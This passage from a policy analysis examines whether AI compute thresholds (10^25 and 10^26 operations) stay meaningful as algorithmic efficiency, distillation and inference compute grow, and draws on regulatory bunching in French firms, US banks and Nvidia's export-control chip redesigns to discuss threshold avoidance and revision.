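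The most recent full count, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, lists 33 models above the European threshold and mentions another 22 that might be. It ends with models from mid-2025, when the true number was probably between 33 and 55, which fits the forecast. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The list includes two Mistral models, so Clark was probably right to guess that the threshold would cover the French company. It also includes a model from the oil company Aramco.

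Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the American threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with a plausible range of 61 to 528 for 2030. Its 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's, but both forecasts rely on the same database.

Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. If a thorough test costs $1 million, as in the earlier invented example, testing them all would cost $22 million in 2025 and $48 million in 2028, which Europe could surely afford. The burden on developers is a better reason to raise the threshold than the cost of testing. The median forecast is three models above 10^28 by the end of 2028, so a developer training a model just above 10^25 would have duties designed for the most advanced systems while using a thousandth of their compute.

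Kumar and Manning point out that whether such a model still deserves attention depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. The answer probably varies by danger. A model that can help somebody make a virus will be just as helpful in 2028 as it was in 2025. An old model's hacking skills may matter less by then, because defenders will have used newer models to find and fix the flaws it can exploit.

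### A threshold that moves with the largest model

If closeness to the frontier is what matters, a regulator could define the threshold relative to the largest model. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator checks the largest existing model every three months, and any new model with at least a tenth of its compute has extra reporting duties. They forecast that such a threshold would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, instead of a growing number.

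A stable count would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan, but the stability comes partly from the forecast's assumption, in step 4, that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models in the same proportions. From 2020 to 2023, the actual count varied from 7 to 19.

A relative threshold is easy to state but hard to use as a focal point, because everyone needs to know how much compute the largest model used. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so a threshold of one-tenth that amount would be 4.6 × 10^25. With the usual threefold margin of error, the real threshold could be from 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10^25, could be on either side of it.

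One company could also move the threshold for everyone else. Before xAI released Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it about ninefold in a day. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been covered before the release and exempt afterward.

A regulator could solve part of this problem by publishing a new threshold every January. Developers would then know the current threshold but not the next one. If the threshold grew fivefold in a year, a training run planned to be exactly at the threshold could finish a year later at a fifth of the new one. Updating the threshold would be even harder between countries, because governments would have to agree on an estimate of a foreign company's largest model each time, whereas a fixed threshold needs only one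 agreement.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), an early and influential objection to fixed lines, recommends a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released in a given year. It also recommends using an index of several performance measures instead of compute alone. Such an index would follow the frontier more closely, but an outsider would need even more information to work out who was covered.

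Raising the threshold to keep pace with frontier models also makes it more likely to miss dangerous models trained with less compute. If the threshold rises fivefold each year while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls, models with that ability will drop below the threshold sooner than they would if it were fixed.

### The same ability for less compute

Researchers call the second kind of drift a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Most define it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Estimates vary widely, and small differences compound each year. The table shows how much compute would be needed in October 2026 to match a hypothetical 10^26-operation model trained in October 2023.

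| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in October 2026 | Chip rent at March 2026 prices | Months until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | $6 million | 25 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | $750,000 | 15 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | $160,000 | 12 |
| 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 | $20,000 | 9 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model as capable as those the American threshold was meant to cover would now fall below the European threshold too.

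The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper that covered only pre-training and used data up to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the sixfold figure. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, because any one test soon becomes too easy to tell the best models apart. They then assumed a simple relationship:

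capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Comparisons of larger and smaller models from the same family, which Meta had trained in the same way, gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

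The weak point is k, which is estimated from 12 models across three generations of Llama. The gain is fivefold a year using only the first generation, fourfold using only the second, and about twentyfold using only the third. Ho and colleagues therefore give a range from no gain to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each score on an index of ten tests, it finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them and draws a line through them. For 2023 to 2025, the median slope is a 16-fold annual drop in the compute needed to reach a given score, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Given other evidence, MIRI's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

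The estimates from MIRI and from Ho and colleagues differ partly because they answer different questions. MIRI measured how quickly later developers match an ability that an earlier model already has. These developers can learn from the first model's published methods and train on its answers, and they know that the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues studied how much improved methods help at the frontier, so their main analysis excluded models trained on the output of larger ones. When they tried a version of MIRI's method in an appendix, they got a median of about tenfold, with a range from 2 to 400.

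The speed at which small developers catch up is the more useful number for a threshold meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely, because those developers will use every available shortcut, including other companies' models.

MIRI's figures may still be too high. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Ho paper, objected in the LessWrong comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, were driving the results. He withdrew the objection when a second analysis without them gave estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold. He agreed that threefold was too low, but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer developers train with particular tests in mind, test questions leak into training data over time, and newer models spend more compute on each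 answer.

MIRI and its critic also forecast the least training compute that a model would need in September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 operations. MIRI predicted 1.9 × 10^23 operations and its critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a very small difference by the standards of this subject.

Ho later reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settled on about tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Some of the lines in MIRI's analysis are fitted to only a few models, and one of them implies a 30,000-fold gain per year.

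Past gains may also not continue at the same rate, because some came from a change that can't be repeated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger models. In small experiments, the transformer needed 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 operations but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. On this account, much of what looks like steady discovery was growth in compute, which let developers benefit more from the same two ideas.

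The paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so its results had to be extrapolated a very long way to reach the size of real models. The paper also doesn't explain why models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better training data is the more likely explanation.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, that as efficiency improves, governments would have to lower the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Limits on compute would no longer be workable, on this account, if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The table's figure for a 20-fold annual gain, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, is what one H100 performs in a year at the speed Meta achieved. It is hard to believe that a single H100 could now take only a year to train a model as capable as one trained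 with 10^26 operations in 2023, which is a reason to doubt that such a high rate can last for three years.

Hooker had made the basic point in 2024, before most of these measurements. She noted that Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. But her examples mostly compare parameter counts, while the legal threshold is measured in operations, and a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. Her wider claim, that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too quickly for a fixed number, has held up better than her examples.

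### Compute that the threshold misses

Efficiency estimates treat training as one block of compute, but developers now improve their models at several stages, and a threshold may count the compute from only some of those stages.

After pre-training, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reasonably left out later training because it usually added only about 1% more compute. MIRI thinks the figure was still below 10% for most models up to 2025, but much higher for some, such as xAI's Grok 4. A law can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California's does, but a unit of compute spent this way may add much more ability than the same unit spent on pre-training. Early reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and one estimate in Epoch AI's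 review is that this improved their results on science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times the training compute. By that measure, a 10^25 FLOP model with reasoning training would match a 10^26 FLOP model without it on those tests.

Outsiders also find it harder than before to track compute, because developers publish so little about this stage that Epoch AI couldn't work out how fast its compute use was growing.

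Developers and users can also spend more compute when a model answers, by having it reason for longer or try many times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and its user can tell when an attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The extra compute is tiny compared with training. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 10,000-token attempt by the largest Llama 3.1 model takes about 8 × 10^15 operations. Fifty attempts take 4 × 10^17, roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute used to train the model. Adding this to the legal count would make no difference, and the developer couldn't know the amount in advance because the user decides how many attempts to make.

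*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a measurement. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers only training compute, so the second model would fall below it.

The cost of answering limits this somewhat. If a dangerous task needed an enormous amount of reasoning, only someone with a large data centre could carry it out, and Barnett notes that governments might already be monitoring such data centres. But cost offers little protection against hacking, since MIRI cites a paper in which AI models developed working attacks for about $24 each.

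A third technique that weakens the link between compute and capability is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. If the same were true of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the copy would need 6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. DistilBERT is much simpler than today's chatbots, so the 3% figure is probably not a reliable guide to them. Still, the usual way of counting includes only the compute used to train the small model, not the larger one. Even the recital of the EU's AI Act that includes synthetic data counts the compute for generating the data, not for training the model that generated it.

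A distilled model can inherit an ability from the original model but generally can't exceed it, so someone has to train a large model first. A compute threshold can therefore catch the first model with a dangerous ability but still miss the models distilled from it.

These methods have probably already let OpenAI build a better model with less compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of tests. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was 0.56 units ahead, about a year's progress at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though with low precision. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and was still one of the most capable models in the world at the time.

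Specialised models are a separate problem, because their danger depends more on the kind of training data than on the amount of compute. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, was trained with about 10^24 operations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate it despite its size, partly because the AI Act lists biological sequences among the factors to consider. ESM3's training compute is also about ten times the threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

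### Does compute still pick out the leaders?

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this but still argue that compute separates the largest developers from the rest. At any one time, if methods are equally good, more compute produces a better model. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability, while the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year. A developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore be about eight months behind, or six to ten months depending on which Llama generation is used. With a hundredth of the compute, it would be roughly a year and a half behind.

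That lead is large enough to matter for a first filter, but it is far from a qualitative difference. It also assumes equal methods, and the record of real models shows how much methods differ. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the index that MIRI used.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 25–30 |
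| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 45–50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek's model scored highest with the least compute. It used less than a hundredth as much as Grok-3, which came out only seven months earlier, and it is the only one of the five below the European threshold. Efficiency gains over time explain some of this, but they don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about as well as Grok-3 with around a thirteenth of the compute, since those two models came out about a week apart.

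The comparison somewhat understates how well compute tracks capability. The index favours recent models because it includes tasks that nobody was training for in 2023, and DeepSeek's model gets its score partly by reasoning at length. The comparison also doesn't show that DeepSeek's model was more dangerous than Grok-3 in every respect. But a regulator that used only the European threshold in late 2025 would have examined Llama 3.1 and ignored DeepSeek's model, even though the latter seems to have needed examination more.

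Two open models with equally large files could be treated differently under compute thresholds, because training compute depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token. Barnett reports that the downloadable files of the leading open models of 2026 take up around a terabyte, or about a trillion parameters at one byte each. Training such a model on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^26 operations if it used every parameter for each token, which is above the American threshold. If it used only 40 billion parameters at a time, as a mixture of experts might, the total would be 7.2 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

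Outsiders usually can't do even this calculation for closed models. Epoch AI's list includes no 2026 models, and it gives no figure for several reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leading models is plausible but rough. Epoch AI estimated the compute of several older closed models from their test scores, so those estimates aren't independent evidence that compute predicts capability.

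Drift also weakens the case for accepting an inaccurate number for the sake of agreement. In the earlier example of five parties, a figure with a 20% error rate was worth using if a disagreement did at least about 1.2 times as much harm as one party's mistake. If drift raised the error rate to 40%, a disagreement would have to do at least 3.75 times as much harm as one party's mistake for the figure to be worth using.

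The defence works best when a new ability first appears. Suppose testers find a dangerous skill in a model trained with 10^27 operations, and developers become ten times more efficient each year. Others could then reproduce the skill with 10^26 operations after one year and with 10^25 after two. The American threshold of 10^26 would therefore probably cover every model with the skill for about a year, and the European threshold of 10^25 for about two.

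## How firms avoid crossing a line

That estimate assumes that developers train their models as they would without the law. But a developer that knows the threshold can plan to stay below it. Firms have done this with many older regulations. Economists call the resulting cluster just below a threshold "bunching".

Economists measure bunching by comparing the actual number of firms of each size with the number they would expect if there were no legal line. They estimate the expected number from the smooth pattern that firm sizes follow further from the line.

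### French firms with 49 workers

When French employers reach 50 workers, they have to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and follow more expensive procedures for mass layoffs, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the sizes of French manufacturers to estimate what these duties cost. Without the 50-worker threshold, the number of firms with n workers would fall roughly in proportion to n^−1.8, so there should be about 96 firms with 50 workers for every 100 with 49. In the tax data, the number of firms drops sharply at 50.

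More firms than expected have 46 to 49 workers, and fewer than expected have 50 to 58. Above that, the number of firms follows the smooth curve again but at a lower level, because the duties make every worker more expensive. Garicano and colleagues calculated that the duties must act like a 2.3% tax on labour to produce this pattern. For a firm with exactly 50 workers, their total cost is only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage. Even so, 12% of firms with 49 workers had the same number two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

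They estimate the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the larger loss comes from unemployment.

These estimates depend on whether the firms really stopped at 49. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted workers from payroll records, which employers can't easily falsify, instead of using the headcount on tax returns. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few workers rose from about 50% just below the line to 70% just above it. Firms with 50 workers tended to leave off one, firms with 51 tended to leave off two, and so on, a pattern that is hard to explain by careless counting.

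A firm risks little by reporting a false headcount on its tax return, because the figure doesn't affect its tax bill and inspectors have no reason to check it. But that figure is often the only one a trade union has when looking for firms that ought to have a works council. The share of firms that had a works council, or had tried to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49.

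Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, because France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. Firms just below the line also invested more per worker, and their annual hours rose by about 3.6%, as if they were trying to produce more without hiring. The investment figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a firm that leaves three people off its tax return will automatically show more investment per declared worker.

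The two sides also disagree about what the payroll records show. Garicano and colleagues got similar cost estimates from the records, mainly because the number of firms above the line was still lower than expected. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the working paper behind the later study, reports that both the spike and the lasting drop appear only in the declared figures. Some French firms probably stay small because of the law, but at least part of the spike consists of firms that grew without declaring it.

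### American banks below $10 billion

Banks are a clearer case because total assets are much harder to misstate than a headcount on a tax form. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed annual stress tests, a cap on debit-card fees and other rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and even stricter rules on those with more than $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) compares the number of banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets to the number with $9 billion to $10 billion. The ratio was 1.09 before the act and 0.42 afterwards. The paper found no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, where the act set no threshold, so the banks weren't just attracted to round numbers.

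The largest bank that shrinks to avoid the rules reveals how much they cost. Let x be the size that this bank would otherwise choose, divided by the threshold. In the model that Alvero and colleagues use, the rules cost the following share of its profits:

cost = 1 − (1 + ln x) / x

They estimated that banks which would otherwise have grown to as much as about $11 billion in assets stayed below $10 billion. With x = 1.1, the formula gives a cost of about 0.4% of profits, in line with their estimate of 0.41%. A bank can be willing to stay 9% smaller to avoid such a small cost because, near its ideal size, it earns very little from the last billion dollars.

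In surveys, banks claimed that the act cost them much more, 1.8% of profits in one and 9.9% in another. The formula implies that if crossing $10 billion had really cost 9.9% of profits, even banks that would otherwise have grown to $17 billion would have stayed below the line.

After Congress relaxed some of the rules in 2018, the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half, and the cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the rules caused the bunching. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) also found that banks just below the lines grew their lending more slowly, so the act affected banks' actual business as well as their accounts.

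### Nvidia's chips for China

The closest case in AI concerns chips rather than models. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on.

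The rule only just covered Nvidia's A100. The chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which calculated just as fast but had links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the links on its more powerful H100 too, and sold that version in China as the H800.

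| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The slower links mattered because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly to train a large model, but engineers could work around much of the problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them.

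In October 2023 the department dropped its link-speed test. A chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, however slow its links were. A chip that scored at least 1,600 also needed one if it had enough processing power per square millimetre, which stopped companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A lower tier, which required at least a notice to the government, began at 2,400 for most large chips.

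Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, 1.3% below that line. Nvidia restored the fast links, which no longer counted, and gave the chip more memory than the H100. The H20 was therefore much worse at training large models but still very good at running them.

In both rounds, Nvidia reduced the quantity that the rule measured and kept or improved other specifications. The rules still left Chinese buyers with a weaker chip each time. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a line, she would control the new chip the next day. A threat like that makes a published number more like a standard, because a company that stays below the number still can't be sure it will be allowed to sell.

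### Four loopholes in a compute threshold

A model developer could respond to a compute threshold in much the same way. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that developers will optimize models to fall below the threshold "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to do this and suggest a fix for each.

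| Method | How it keeps the count down | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer stops the main training run below the threshold and adds later training that the law may not count | Count later training if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a model | The developer trains a new model with the help of an older one, for example by distillation | Cover the new model if the older one was above the threshold, or make the threshold up to ten times lower |
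| Expanding a model | The developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute | Lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious |
| Inference | The developer trains less but has the model compute longer for each answer | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it to the total |

The first method was possible because Biden's order didn't say whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 did mention fine-tuning, but Pistillo and Villalobos read it as covering only models that started above 10^26 operations. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25, and stayed outside the law even though the two stages totaled 1.4 × 10^26.

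Their 15% rule is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from a disguised second training run. They calculated that a model needs about 14.4% more training compute before its prediction errors fall by 2%, which is roughly the smallest improvement researchers can reliably detect. The rule would spare the many people who make small changes to public models, but it would create another line to stay below. A developer could add 14% more compute to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, reach almost 1.03 × 10^26, and still not be covered.

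A developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller one that stays below. Rules could sensibly cover the smaller model on the basis of the larger one, provided that regulators can find out about models that a company uses only internally.

The tenfold reduction would have much wider effects because training on another model's output is now so common that the lower threshold, 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe, could become the main one. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had passed 10^24 by the end of 2024. That number is less reassuring now that a run of that size costs around $1 million.

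The fix for inference is the hardest to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about 99% of a model's training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations and used this way would count as 5 × 10^25, above the European threshold. But the ratio differs for mathematics and programming. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the method may be uneconomical, because the developer bears the extra cost every time somebody uses the model.

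These fixes would make the count follow capability more closely but also harder to apply. To tell whether a rival's model was covered, a developer would need to know how the rival had trained it, including which older models it had used.

### How current laws count later training

Current laws mostly close the first loophole by also counting the compute used in later training. Under California's SB 53, a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has passed the 10^26 threshold. The statute also counts compute used for other material modifications, so it covers a developer that expands its own model if the total passes the threshold. It does not adjust for the compute saved by expanding a model rather than training one from scratch.

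The EU also counts compute cumulatively. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model, so the developer can't restart the count by renaming an updated version.

The cumulative count is harder to apply when another company modifies a model. If it covered those companies too, a start-up that spent $500 adapting a large public model would take on duties for the whole model. California's wording might have this result if read literally. Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

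The one-third test protects small firms well, but it misses large modifications to the largest models. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a third of that is about 1.27 × 10^25. Another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify the model without meeting the test, even though that exceeds the European threshold for a new model. If three companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute used for the version it received, the final model would have 2.2 times the compute of the original.

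The Commission describes its test as indicative, so it could still decide that a smaller modification matters. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. These powers make deliberate avoidance riskier, but they also reduce the certainty that a numerical threshold is supposed to give.

Splitting into smaller companies is another old way to stay under a size threshold. Garicano and colleagues found the break at 50 workers even among French firms that didn't belong to a larger group, so splitting couldn't explain the whole effect. The FRONTIER Act would address such splitting by counting affiliates in its financial tests.

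### Have AI developers stayed below 10^25 or 10^26?

No developer seems to have said publicly that it kept a training run below either threshold for legal reasons. A model that falls below a threshold isn't by itself evidence that its developer was avoiding the law. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less than 10^26 operations, but no American law with that threshold was in force when the model came out in August 2025. DeepSeek's efficient models fall below the European threshold, but DeepSeek had good reasons to save compute anyway, because chips were expensive and American export controls made them hard to get.

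Epoch AI's data probably wouldn't show bunching even if it were happening. Garicano and colleagues estimated the measurement error in French firm sizes at about 0.12 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 12%. They also showed that an error of 0.5 would make the law's effect nearly invisible on a graph. If Epoch AI's threefold margin is a 90% range, its error is about 0.67 on the same scale.

There are also very few models to study. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2026. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about two would be above the European threshold by 10% or less. If those two were missing, nobody could tell whether the cause was the law or chance.

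Still, a threshold that brings only reporting duties will probably cause little bunching. Suppose a developer needed ten extra employees, at $200,000 each, to write the reports required above 10^26. The $2 million would be little more than 1% of the $163 million needed to rent the chips for a training run of that size at March 2026 prices.

The banks show that a small cost can still matter to a firm that would otherwise end up just above the line. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations might well cut its run to 10^26 to avoid some paperwork, since by the formula from Ho and colleagues it would lose only as much capability as the frontier gains in about 11 days. But a developer planning to use 5 × 10^26 would fall about six months behind by making the same cut, and no leading company would accept that to avoid writing a report. Any bunching should therefore be limited to the few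 developers whose plans fall close to the line.

Heavier duties would tempt more firms to avoid crossing a threshold. Nvidia cut the H100's link speed by more than half because it would otherwise have needed a licence for every sale in a very large market. A compute threshold that triggered a ban or a long wait for government approval would give developers a similar reason to redesign their models.

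### Following the number or the risk

Bunching shows that a line affects what firms do. The banks that stayed below $10 billion knew where the line was and expected regulators to enforce it. But bunching doesn't show that the line is a focal point, because a bank would stop at $9.9 billion to save money even if every other bank ignored the line.

Bunching also shows that firms respond to the threshold rather than the risk. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is about as likely to fail as one with $10.1 billion, and 52 workers need a works council just as much when their employer reports only 49.

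How much it matters that firms avoid crossing a line depends on the line's purpose. If it is a cap, such as MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10^24 operations, a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^23 is complying. The cap works as long as the developer doesn't make up the difference in some other way.

If the line is used to select which models to test, developers defeat its purpose by staying just below it. Suppose five developers plan training runs of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and each cuts its run to just below a threshold of 10^26. Their models would be almost as capable, but the regulator would hear about none of them instead of all five. The regulator would have been better off if the developers had never known the threshold, but with a secret threshold they wouldn't know when they had to report.

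Tiered duties like those in the FRONTIER Act give a developer less reason to stay just below any one line, though the developer would still go from no duties to some at 10^26.

None of this helps if developers report the wrong number. French researchers could find the missing workers because employers had to file payroll records for a different purpose and faced heavy fines for mistakes in them. The nearest equivalent for AI is the records of companies that rent out chips. Developers that own their data centres don't appear in those records, so a regulator would need another record that the developer has little reason to falsify, such as the site's electricity use.

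## How lines are moved or abandoned

In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. By 2004 most new desktop computers could perform between 6,000 and 12,000 million, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. Under the original limit, a shop sending an office computer abroad would have needed the licence once meant for supercomputers. The department raised the limit repeatedly, and within ten years it was almost a thousand times higher. By then, officials were basing it largely on what manufacturers were about to sell.

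A compute threshold for AI soon covers the wrong models if nobody updates it. But if officials update it readily, developers can hope that the next revision will exempt them, and they have less reason to treat the current number as final.

### Why one small change can lead to another

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why people who want a small change but not a large one don't make the small change and stop there. He answers that some changes also alter the people who decide on the next one.

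In Alexander's main example, somebody offers Gandhi $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would accept five pills, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. But after five pills he would be slightly less of a pacifist and would accept becoming another 5% more murderous. The same would be true after the next five, so he never reaches a natural place to stop. Five pills has no special importance as a limit until Gandhi commits to it. Alexander's solution is for him to do so before the first pill, perhaps by giving a friend his most valued possessions to destroy if he takes more than five.

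Another of Alexander's examples is a man who plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 another ten seem just as worthwhile. He can stop only if he sees the choice as one between stopping at midnight and playing all night. It helps that midnight is a round number. If he first thinks about this at 12:01, he will find it harder to commit to stopping at 12:10, which nobody would pick out as an obvious bedtime.

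The essay's political example is a country with 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and a 49% atheist minority that wants to ban them all. The believers can block any ban if they vote together. Suppose they let the government ban three religions that most of them dislike, and the members of those three then drop out of politics. The atheists would then outnumber the remaining believers by 49% to 48%.

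Whether raising a compute threshold builds pressure to raise it again depends on what the threshold does. Suppose a government caps training at 10^26 operations and then raises the cap to 10^27. By the next review, companies will have spent billions of dollars on chips and data centres for the larger runs. Those data centres would be worth more under a higher cap, so the lobby for another increase will be stronger. A reporting threshold has almost the opposite effect. Moving it from 10^26 to 10^27 exempts the smaller developers, who found the reports hardest to afford, and leaves a few rich companies that have less reason to fight for another increase.

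Alexander also gives a counterexample to his own argument. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban other unpopular opinions, and he suggests that tradition has made the exception a new Schelling point. He concludes that a slippery slope exists only where a policy changes people's willingness or ability to oppose later ones. So revising a compute threshold once needn't lead to further revisions if people can unite to defend the new number as easily as the old one.

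### Wearing a line down

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described how someone can defeat a line without openly crossing it, by taking steps that are each too small to be worth a fight. He called these salami tactics. In his example, a parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, with no more of him under water than before, and then wades about. Before long he is swimming, and the parent is only telling him not to go out of sight.

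Rivals that agree on a compute limit can lose it through a series of small violations. If one developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations under an agreed limit of 10^26, the other may decide that ending the agreement over 10% would be foolish. But if each new model can exceed the last tolerated one by 10%, the developer will be training with more than ten times the limit after 25 models. A developer that wants to keep the limit has to react to the first small violation, even though that violation does hardly any harm.

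Governments in a crisis often look for gains that the other side's threats don't clearly cover, as they did in the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In those crises, they often tried to make these gains by a fait accompli, a sudden move that leaves the opponent to choose between accepting it and starting a fight.

The political scientists Altman and Miller have examined this problem in nuclear proliferation. A government that threatens sanctions or force to stop another from getting the bomb has to choose which step to forbid, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Altman and Miller ask which weaknesses in each red line a country could exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment.

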